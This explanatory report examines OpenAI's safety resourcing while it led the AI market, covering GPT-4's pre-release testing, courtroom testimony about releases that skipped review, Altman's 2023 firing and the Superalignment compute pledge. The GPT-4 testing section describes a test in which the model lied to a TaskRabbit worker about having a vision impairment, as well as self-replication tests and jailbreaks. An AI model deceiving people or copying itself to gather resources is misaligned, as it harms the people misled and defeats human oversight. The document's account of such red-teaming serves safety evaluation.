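# OpenAI's Spending on Safety While It Led the AI Market After ChatGPT

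## OpenAI's market lead and what counts as spending on safety

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company best known for ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022. It led the market for AI models for roughly the next two and a half years. Early in that period, it said publicly that it would grow more cautious as its systems grew more powerful. Some of its safety staff later left and said it had put products ahead of safety. Judging between these accounts requires dates for OpenAI's lead and a way to measure what a company devotes to safety.

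OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for larger-scale research, and the nonprofit has controlled that subsidiary ever since, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. A reorganisation in October 2025 turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which must advance its stated mission as well as earn money, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owns 26 percent of the company but appoints its whole board. Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion since 2019 according to the news site The Decoder, owns about 27 percent. Current and former employees and other investors hold the rest.

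OpenAI's business was small before ChatGPT. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, estimate that its language model GPT-3 brought in at most tens of millions of dollars a year. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), recalled in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company released ChatGPT as a "research preview" and that nobody predicted how widely people would adopt it. Bove (2023) reported in *Sam Altman says he can imagine ways that ChatGPT ‘breaks capitalism’* that it had a million users in as little as five days. OpenAI followed it with a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023.

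### Dating the lead

OpenAI has led in number of users from the start. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and more than 200 million in August 2024, according to figures OpenAI gave reporters, which the programmer Simon Willison (2024) collected on his blog. 孙 (2026) reported in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* that OpenAI counted 1.2 billion by October 2026.

The research firm Sensor Tower (2026), which estimates how many different people use each AI assistant on phones and the web, reported in June 2026 that ChatGPT's share of users had fallen below half for the first time in March. By late May it was 46.4 percent, against 27.7 percent for Google's Gemini and 10.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude, according to Ubergizmo's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Loses Majority AI Assistant Market Share* (2026). ChatGPT's lead over Claude was much larger on phones alone. Its app passed a billion monthly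 users in May, as Reuters' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time* (2026) reported, while ChannelNews relayed an estimate of 56 million for Claude.

OpenAI lost business customers much earlier. The best-known figures come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic and so has a financial interest in the results. Menlo Ventures (2025) put OpenAI's share of business use at 50 percent at the end of 2023 and 25 percent in mid-2025, by which time Anthropic had 32 percent and Google 20. The firm's 2024 edition, which Willison quotes, had OpenAI at 34 percent and Anthropic at 24. For the 2025 figures, Menlo asked about 150 technical decision-makers at companies building AI applications what share of their AI work ran on each model, and weighted the answers by the size of each application. These shares measure use, not spending. A sample of 150 can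 easily be off by several percentage points, so the month in which Anthropic overtook OpenAI is uncertain, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a fall by half.

In revenue OpenAI stayed in front for another year.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $2 billion (annualised) | $41 million |
| 2024 | $6 billion (annualised) | $386 million |
| 2025 | over $20 billion (annualised) | $4.6 billion |
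| First quarter of 2026 | about $5.7 billion | about $4.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | about $17 billion |

OpenAI's yearly figures come from Friar, and Anthropic's come from its filing for a stock market listing, as summarised in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026). The two columns are not exactly comparable. An annualised figure multiplies recent revenue out to a full year, which makes a fast-growing company look larger. OpenAI's annualised revenue for 2023 was only $1 billion according to You and Bye. Even so, OpenAI's revenue was many times Anthropic's through 2024.

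The second-quarter figures come from unnamed sources who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026); OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The first-quarter row was calculated by subtraction, using the growth rate and half-year total that PYMNTS and Forlini give. OpenAI's third-quarter figure also comes from an anonymous source, a single person, and OpenAI declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which adds that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. That difference could narrow the gap but would have to be very large to reverse it.

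OpenAI's clear lead was shortest when measured by model quality. The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into an index of capability. GPT-4 topped that index for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. From then until June 2026, seventeen models held first place, for a median of about seven weeks each. Claude 3 Opus also took first place in user ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, in late March 2024, but an updated GPT-4 regained it by 12 April, as The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena* (2024) reported.

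The seven-week median makes OpenAI's position look weaker than it was, because Epoch measures each model's lead separately and a company can overtake itself. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024 and its o1 for the next 98, so OpenAI was ahead for more than six months, until late March 2025. It led again from June 2025 into October with o3-pro and then GPT-5. Epoch also works out these leads in hindsight, and nobody at OpenAI in the summer of 2023 could have known that GPT-4 would stay ahead for another eight months. It also treats any higher score as a new lead, even when the difference is within the margin of error.

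OpenAI's lead lasted two and a half years if counted from ChatGPT's release to Menlo's mid-2025 survey. It lasted about three and a half years if measured by revenue, and a little under one year if measured by an unbroken advantage in model quality.

### Compute, staff, testing time and authority

Companies rarely publish a safety budget, and a budget figure would miss much of what matters. Safety resourcing, meaning what a company gives to safety work, is easier to track by looking at four things that safety teams need and product teams often want too.

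Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips called GPUs, that companies use to train, test and run AI models. Safety researchers need it because they study models by training and running them. Much of this work is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems that people cannot easily check. According to Friar, OpenAI's total compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. A safety team whose compute doubled over those two years would still have ended with a much smaller share than it started with, so it matters whether a claim about compute refers to an amount or a share.

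Staff covers how many people work on safety, how senior they are, and whether they stay. Headcounts are an unreliable measure because a company can move people between teams or relabel their work.

Testing time is how long a company allows for pre-release testing, the safety tests that staff or outside experts run before the public gets a model. It is usually measured in calendar days, which mean less if the testers had an early version that the company later changed.

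The last resource is the authority to delay or stop a release, which costs nothing until someone uses it but can then be very expensive. If a committee has this authority on paper but has never used it, outsiders will usually struggle to tell whether the committee is weak or has never reviewed a model worth stopping.

OpenAI divided its safety work in 2023 and 2024 among several teams, roughly by how far off the danger lay:

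- Safety Systems worked on misuse and harmful output in current models and products, ChatGPT among them.
- Preparedness, which OpenAI announced in October 2023, tested new models for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.
- Superalignment, which existed from July 2023 to May 2024, studied how to align AI much smarter than humans, and OpenAI promised that problem 20 percent of the compute it had secured by the team's founding.
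- AGI Readiness, which OpenAI disbanded in October 2024, advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI.
- Mission Alignment, which dates from September 2024, had the job of keeping the company's work tied to its stated mission.

The chief executive and the board held the power to stop a release. OpenAI and Microsoft also had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. In May 2024 OpenAI's board added a Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI says oversees safety and security practices across the company.

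Some spending is hard to count this way. The techniques that make a chatbot follow instructions also make it a better product, and OpenAI has called ChatGPT an early example of its progress towards better-aligned models. On that view, a large part of the product budget is safety spending. The view has some merit, but a measure that counts ChatGPT as safety work cannot show whether OpenAI ever prioritised ChatGPT over safety. Compute, staff, testing time and authority are more useful measures because a product launch and a safety team can compete for each of them.

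### What OpenAI said it would do with a lead

OpenAI's fullest early statement on competition and safety is the Charter it published in 2018, when it had no significant commercial lead. OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

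That promise covers the case where OpenAI is behind. For a period when OpenAI is ahead, the Charter has only general duties, such as doing the research needed to make AGI safe and minimising conflicts of interest. A reader could cite the Charter for slowing down or for speeding up, since it also gives OpenAI a reason to want the lead. It states that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that policy and safety advocacy alone would achieve too little.

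Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more specific in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release and a few weeks before GPT-4's. His essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* promises that OpenAI will become more cautious as its systems approach AGI, and more cautious than many users would like. It calls for safety to progress faster relative to capabilities. It says that efforts like OpenAI's should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and that the most advanced developers may at some point need to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models. Altman also expected that AGI developers would have to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

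The essay also pointed to OpenAI's structure as a safeguard. A cap on investors' returns was meant to give the company less reason to chase unlimited profit and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. The cap was in place throughout the two and a half years of OpenAI's lead. The October 2025 reorganisation replaced it with ordinary stock.

Yet in the same essay, Altman argues for releasing models early and often. He thought gradual releases of stronger systems would be safer for society than a sudden jump in capability, and he wanted to promote wider use. He would change course if the balance of benefit and harm shifted, for instance because releases were speeding up an unsafe race. This position makes OpenAI's record harder to judge, since the company can describe a fast launch as part of its safety strategy. But it does not justify inadequate testing before each launch or withholding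 compute from alignment research.

Critics immediately doubted the promises. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a response on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, compared OpenAI to an oil company that carries on as normal while promising to behave very well at some indefinite point in the future. It asked whether OpenAI's leaders were lying and whether, if they were sincere, their commercial interest would keep them waiting for a final proof of danger that never arrives. The second worry is more useful because it can be checked by looking for the moments when caution was supposed to begin.

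By April 2026, OpenAI's statement of principles no longer included the Charter's best-known promise, to step aside for another project, according to Desmarais's (2026) comparison of the two texts in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. In the new text, *Our principles*, Altman (2026) instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That leaves open who decides when such a period has begun.

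### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

A lead might make a company more careful. A firm with no close rival can delay a model for two months and lose few customers, and it can use its revenue to pay researchers whose work won't earn money soon. If this happened at OpenAI, safety work should have done best while the lead was widest, especially during the year when GPT-4 was the leading model, and should have come under pressure as rivals narrowed the gap. Delays would be especially good evidence if OpenAI held back a finished model while customers were waiting for it.

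A lead might instead tempt a company to press its advantage. Friar describes a cycle in which compute leads to better models, better models bring in users, and users bring in revenue that pays for more compute. In a business like that, each month of delay costs more than a month's sales, and the leader has the most to lose. Friar also writes that more compute in those years would have brought customers and revenue faster. The cycle doesn't include safety work, but the piece is about the business model, so the omission is weak evidence of how OpenAI treated safety. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had failed to deliver compute it promised for safety work, or had cut tests short, in months when no competitor had a comparable model.

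Another possibility is that OpenAI's leaders never believed they were ahead. The lead is clear in hindsight, but in 2023 they faced Google, a far richer company, and relied on a single supplier of compute. People who believe a rival is about to pass them act as if they were behind. Messages or schedules from the time that tie a launch date to a competitor's plans would support this, as would signs that product teams were also short of chips. Later interviews would be weaker evidence, because "we were in a race" is also a convenient excuse.

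A company may rush a launch either to press its advantage or because it fears losing it, so a rushed launch alone doesn't show which motive was behind it. The timing helps a little, because OpenAI lost its lead in model quality before it lost its lead in revenue. In the spring of 2024, it had just lost first place in model quality but still had many times Anthropic's revenue. If OpenAI allowed ample time for testing before that spring and rushed it afterward, the cause was probably competition over models, not a lack of money for safety. If testing was already rushed in early 2023, when no competitor was close, then either OpenAI was pressing its advantage or its leaders did not believe they had one. Caution that came only later, such as the decision to shelve a model in September 2026, after Anthropic had passed OpenAI in revenue, would count against the idea that a comfortable lead makes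 a company careful.

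## The safety review of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the board's dispute with Altman

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT, and released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It spent those seven months testing the model and trying to make it safer. OpenAI started most of this work before it led the market, so the work serves as a baseline for the company's later conduct.

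### Seven months of testing

The main record of the work is OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a report published with the model that describes its safety tests and their results. OpenAI said it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before the launch. It had also tested some versions of the model saved during training.

In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, in fields including chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law, healthcare and alignment research. They did red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. OpenAI acknowledged that the group leaned towards highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that it had probably favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already worried about.

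The testers put the same questions about weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI thought this would help people without scientific training most. The testers could not get the model to design new biochemical substances, and its longer answers were often vague or wrong. One tester connected GPT-4 to chemistry databases and a synthesis planner and used it to find alternatives to a leukaemia drug that could be bought. OpenAI warned that the same method could find substitutes for dangerous compounds. The cybersecurity testers found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at exploiting them. It did write convincing phishing emails when a tester supplied background on the target.

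The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. ARC put the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate to copies of itself, then tested whether the program, given a cloud server and a little money, could earn more and set up further copies. The versions ARC tried were ineffective at this. But in one task the model claimed to have a vision impairment to persuade a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA for it.

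ARC never had the final version of GPT-4, which solved problems better and could handle longer texts, and it could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further for the task. OpenAI conceded that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and fine-tune the model. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of replicating on its own, which was reasonable given how badly the earlier versions had done, but it released the model without waiting for those tests.

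OpenAI kept changing GPT-4 until shortly before the launch. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a version from 23 February as non-final, and OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before release. It had already tested several similar versions, so it knew the model better than the four-day gap suggests. Still, it spent most of the six months on versions that the public never used.

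OpenAI used what the testers found to retrain GPT-4. Human trainers ranked the model's answers, a second model learned to predict those rankings, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 to give answers that would rank highly. To teach it when to refuse, OpenAI also had a copy of GPT-4 use a written rubric to classify each answer, for example as a proper refusal, an evasive one or disallowed content. OpenAI then rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones.

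In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 complied with requests for disallowed content 82 percent less often than GPT-3.5. On a standard set of prompts, it produced toxic text 0.73 percent of the time, compared with 6.48 percent for GPT-3.5. But OpenAI called its safeguards limited and sometimes brittle, and users could still bypass them with specially worded prompts known as jailbreaks.

OpenAI collected answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as false and used them to train GPT-4 to make fewer factual errors. This supports Altman's argument that releasing systems early helps make later ones safer, at least for mistakes that ordinary users can spot.

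OpenAI's market lead cannot explain why it tested GPT-4 this thoroughly, because it began recruiting testers before it released ChatGPT. It had also used outside red teams since launching the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The lead could have affected how long testing continued after November. By then OpenAI had a hit product and a much stronger model nearly ready, yet it waited another three and a half months, which is some evidence of restraint. But outsiders don't know what schedule OpenAI had in mind before ChatGPT, so they cannot tell whether the chatbot's success shortened or lengthened the wait.

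OpenAI worried that launching GPT-4 would speed up a race among AI developers and lower safety standards, and it gave this as one reason for the six months of safety work. It also recruited forecasters with good track records to predict how the launch would affect that race. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow the race, as would a quieter announcement. OpenAI called the forecasting method experimental and launched in March. No competitor had a comparable model at the time, so OpenAI could probably have waited longer without falling behind. The decision to launch is consistent with a company pressing its advantage, but equally consistent with its leaders not believing they had one.

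### What Musk's lawsuit can prove

Most of the detailed evidence about failures in the review process comes from the spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its investor Microsoft. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk argued his $38 million in donations had created a charitable trust, which OpenAI's leaders breached by turning a nonprofit project into a business that enriched them. He sought as much as $134 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit arm, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and a reversal of the 2025 reorganisation. The defendants denied the allegations and said that Musk had put no conditions on his gifts, had himself taken part in talks about a for-profit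 subsidiary, had waited too long to sue, and wanted to help xAI.

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to agree unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Michigan Public (2026). Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jury did not rule on the merits, so the outcome neither confirms nor refutes the testimony about safety. Before testimony began, the judge had told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*.

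Much of the evidence should be treated with caution because it was assembled by lawyers for Elon Musk, a competitor of OpenAI, who had reason to choose the most damaging witnesses and passages from recorded depositions. One of their witnesses, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, criticised OpenAI's governance. He charged $1,500 an hour and estimated his earnings from the case at $300,000 to $375,000, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. Schizer based his opinions on facts that Musk's lawyers asked him to assume, so his testimony is not evidence for those facts.

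Musk's credibility on safety was also limited. Under cross-examination, he agreed that running an AI company for profit creates "some safety risk," including at xAI, Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reported. Altman's lawyers complained in a legal brief that his cross-examination included "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations," according to Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court*. Miller (2026) reported that several witnesses, including OpenAI's chief futurist, disputed that the company had abandoned its safety commitments.

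But the former directors and executives testified under oath, mostly about events they had taken part in, and some had given similar accounts before. Helen Toner, a former director, had given part of hers in a 2024 podcast, as Robertson and Lopatto noted in The Verge's live coverage of the trial, so her claims are harder to dismiss as produced for Musk's benefit. Two of the most important witnesses, former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and former chief technology officer Mira Murati, have another interest to weigh, since each founded an AI company after leaving OpenAI.

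### Releases that bypassed review

ChatGPT is the earliest case. Toner testified that the board learned of its launch through social media and not from the company's leaders, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Robertson and Lopatto report that she saw screenshots on Twitter, but a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* says she first heard of it because an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew. In both versions, the news reached her outside the normal channels. Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, also testified about the failure to inform the board, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

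Toner said she was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed. She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee the company. In court, Altman denied the wider charge of dishonesty. Friar recalled that OpenAI expected little of ChatGPT, so executives may simply have thought the launch too minor to report. Even so, they would have been deciding alone which releases the board heard about, leaving it unable to stop the others.

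This happened before OpenAI had a large consumer business to protect. Whatever caused it, the cause was not the commercial success that followed.

The other early lapse involved Microsoft. It had a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, separate from OpenAI's board of directors. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the companies had set up the joint board's procedures in 2021. They agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. Staff then prepared documents for the reviewers describing the risks found, the tests run and the safeguards added.

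Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and later worked on its AGI Readiness team, testified that Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. TechCrunch does not report how she learned of this. Campbell said the model itself did not present a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents so that people could rely on the review process once models became more dangerous.

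Campbell's opinion that the risk was small is more believable because Musk's lawyers called her as a witness and it did not help their case. She also conceded that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. The system card complicates her view of the risk, because OpenAI wrote in it that it had designed and tested its safeguards mostly in English and from an American point of view, and had not thoroughly tested them in other languages. A release in India could therefore have reached users for whom the safeguards were least proven.

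The date of the Indian release is uncertain. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* says Microsoft publicly tested a Bing chatbot there in November 2022 and that users were already complaining about its behaviour. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* says Microsoft told reporters in February 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models". Neither report establishes when Indian users first got GPT-4. If they got it in November 2022, the lapse happened at about the same time as ChatGPT's launch, and OpenAI's market lead played no part in it.

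Microsoft told the British government in October 2023 that GPT-4 was among the models that had gone through the joint review. This is consistent with Campbell's testimony if the review took place after the release in India. In that case, the process would have worked for the main launch and failed for a smaller one, roughly as one would expect when a rule depends on busy product teams remembering to follow it.

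Bing users elsewhere also got GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. Microsoft launched Bing Chat as a limited preview in February 2023, while OpenAI was still finishing the model. OpenAI warned Microsoft to move slowly because it would take time to reduce inaccurate and strange answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by TechYes. Microsoft went ahead, and within days users were getting insulting, dishonest and sulky replies. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations. Microsoft says that experts from both companies had tested the system extensively, and that it released Bing Chat in stages so that it could fix problems before more people had access.

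By the Journal's account, OpenAI was the more cautious partner. The case still counts against OpenAI's safety resourcing, because the company either lacked the authority to make Microsoft wait or did not use it. Months of testing protect the public less when a partner can release the model before the testing is finished.

A later incident involved Altman directly. Murati testified in a recorded deposition that he told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "No", Peters reported in *OpenAI's former CTO Mira Murati testifies Sam Altman lied about AI safety*. This is the most serious allegation about the review process because it describes the chief executive trying to bypass it, and it comes from the person he spoke to.

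The consequences are less clear. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one, according to Piedmont Exedra. But TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*, a secondhand summary of the deposition, reports that Murati checked with OpenAI's general counsel, Jason Kwon, and then put the model through the board's review anyway. If she and Molo were talking about the same model, Molo overstated his case, and the review took place because Murati checked what she had been told.

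### The firing and return of Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive. The board's six members were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three independent directors: Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora. OpenAI (2023) said in a public statement that the board removed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. The statement did not mention a dangerous model or a disputed launch. The board named Murati interim chief executive.

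GPT-4 was then eight months into its year as the leading model, and no rival was forcing OpenAI to hurry. That autumn was the directors' best chance to slow the company down for safety.

They later testified to a different purpose. Toner said the process began when Sutskever brought her his concerns, and that the directors acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, with no single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’ in trial*, 2026). Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had been considering the problem for about a year, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Murati testified that Altman had undermined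 her and did not always tell the truth, though she also criticised Musk for "creating chaos" among executives.

McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" that she traced to Altman's behaviour. According to TechCrunch, she also discussed how Altman had misled another director by saying that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Toner had published a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety. McCauley said the directors oversaw the for-profit company mainly through the information it gave them, and they had lost confidence in that information.

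Altman told the court that he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said. When asked on cross-examination whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, he said he had heard people say that.

Altman returned within five days, after employees protested, Microsoft worked to restore him, and the directors gave in. TechCrunch noted that the firing coincided with a tender offer, an arranged chance for employees to sell shares. That gave many of them a financial reason to want the crisis over. Sutskever signed the letter calling for Altman's return. He testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed, which does not amount to withdrawing what he had written in the memo.

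Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Sutskever's standing inside OpenAI affected the Superalignment team's ability to claim compute. D'Angelo stayed, joined by two new directors, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Altman told staff on his return, in a message OpenAI published, that his first priority was research and further investment in safety, ahead of products and customers. Campbell, who also testified about the closing of her team, said she worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones.

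Taylor and Summers then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. They found that Altman's firing followed a breakdown in trust and "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. They also found that the board had acted within its powers but hastily and without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

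The summary has limits as evidence. Two directors who joined under the deal that brought Altman back commissioned the review, and OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted. Outsiders therefore cannot check what the lawyers asked about the Deployment Safety Board. But not all the findings favoured Altman. WilmerHale judged that the old board's public statement accurately described its reasons for removing him, and the main reason in that statement was his lack of candour.

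TechCrunch, by contrast, counts the Indian release among the "red flags" that led to the firing. This conflicts with WilmerHale's finding if the directors feared what GPT-4 might do in India, but much less if they objected to the company skipping its own review and not keeping them informed. The second reading seems more likely because it matches both the 2023 statement and what Toner and McCauley said under oath. On that reading, people who cite the firing as a failed attempt to stop a dangerous model are going beyond the evidence.

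The episode is only indirect evidence of the board's authority over releases, because in none of these accounts did the board try to block one. It used a larger power by dismissing Altman, who decided on releases, but could not make the dismissal last a week. The directors were partly at fault. They gave employees and Microsoft no warning and the public very little explanation. A better-prepared board that could point to a specific safety failure might have kept more of the staff on its side. But however well the board prepared, employees would still have had shares to sell and Microsoft would still have had billions invested. OpenAI's commercial success had made both more powerful, and any later director who thought of holding back a major product would have had to consider how they would react.

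## The promise of 20 percent of computing power

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team and made the 20 percent pledge on 5 July 2023, while GPT-4 was still the leading model. Altman's essay that February had promised caution in general terms, whereas the pledge had a number and a deadline. Outsiders still cannot check whether OpenAI kept it, partly because of how OpenAI worded it and partly because the company does not appear to have published any account of what it has spent.

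Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, led the new team and wrote the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast amounts of compute to work out how to align stronger systems. The announcement also advertised jobs on the team, and applicants could infer from the pledge that they would have chips to work with.

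The pledge appears twice in the announcement. In the opening lines, OpenAI says it is starting a team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it says it will dedicate the compute "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment".

### Reading the pledge

Both versions cover only compute that OpenAI had "secured to date". Leike told the podcaster Daniel Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that the phrase meant everything OpenAI had access to at the time, plus everything it had put in purchase orders for. The pledge therefore set aside a fixed amount, however much the company grew afterwards. When Filan asked whether OpenAI would keep to the same proportion as new chips arrived, Leike said that depended on the work, which might need less than the promised amount or so much more that the team would have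 to ask for it. He expected to get more if he had a good use for it.

Leike also told Filan that OpenAI chose 20 percent because the number had to be large enough to show that the company was serious. A much larger share, he said, would have raised doubts about whether OpenAI could deliver it and still train leading models.

Many people thought OpenAI had pledged a fifth of all its computing power. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, told its newsletter readers that the new team was "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". The South China Morning Post wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", as if the four years applied to acquiring the compute rather than dedicating it to the project. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, introducing his interview with Leike, said OpenAI would give the project over 20 percent of its computational resources. These mistakes made OpenAI look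 more generous than it was, because a fifth of a fast-growing total is far more than a fifth of what the company had secured when it made the pledge in 2023.

The phrase "over the next four years" is also ambiguous, because "compute" can mean chips or the work they do. If OpenAI promised a fifth of its chips, alignment researchers could use 20 percent of its 2023 capacity in each of the four years. If it promised a fixed amount of work, such as a fifth of what its 2023 chips could do in a year, it could provide 5 percent of its 2023 capacity each year or deliver nearly all of the work at the end.

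Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* that the team never learned which reading was right. One anonymous source familiar with the team's work told Kahn that nobody had said whether to expect 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. Leike and Sutskever share the blame for the vague wording, since they wrote it, but the executives who allocated chips could have settled the matter at any time by giving the team a schedule.

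Leike told Filan that he wanted to know within two years which techniques to use, and to have mostly finished the automated researcher within three. The heaviest use of compute would come after that, when the system was running, so late delivery would have suited the research plan. He also admitted that the team still had a lot to learn about using its compute wisely. But by Kahn's account executives were already turning down the team's requests for more compute, which weakens both points as a defence of a slow start.

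It is easier to establish who was supposed to get the compute. Most readers took "this effort" in the announcement's opening lines to mean the new team. The fuller version says the compute is for the problem the team was working on, calls the team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet", and expects many other teams to contribute. About two weeks after the announcement, Leike told Wiblin that the compute was "allocated to solve the problem, not necessarily for this particular team". His team might develop a method, for example, and a team better at scaling might then use much of the compute on it. Leike had an incentive to claim the compute for his own team, so his statement is good evidence that OpenAI never reserved it for a single team.

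The pledge is most naturally read as covering compute for work on aligning superintelligence, whichever team did it, but not for routine product safety. In its announcement, OpenAI described the new team's research as additional to its existing work on making models like ChatGPT safer and on risks such as misuse, disinformation and bias. Leike made the same distinction to Wiblin, saying that work on current systems would continue alongside the ChatGPT product while his project took on "alignment problems that we don't really have yet".

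### What the pledge was worth

A hypothetical example shows how much the readings differ. Suppose OpenAI's capacity was C in July 2023 and tripled every year. Over four years, it would have C + 3C + 9C + 27C = 40C to use.

- Setting aside 20 percent of C each year uses 4 × 0.2C = 0.8C, or 2 percent of the total.
- Setting aside 5 percent of C each year uses 4 × 0.05C = 0.2C, or 0.5 percent of the total.
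- Setting aside 20 percent of whatever OpenAI had each year, as many readers expected, would use 8C.

The popular version of the pledge is thus worth ten to forty times as much as the versions that the text supports.

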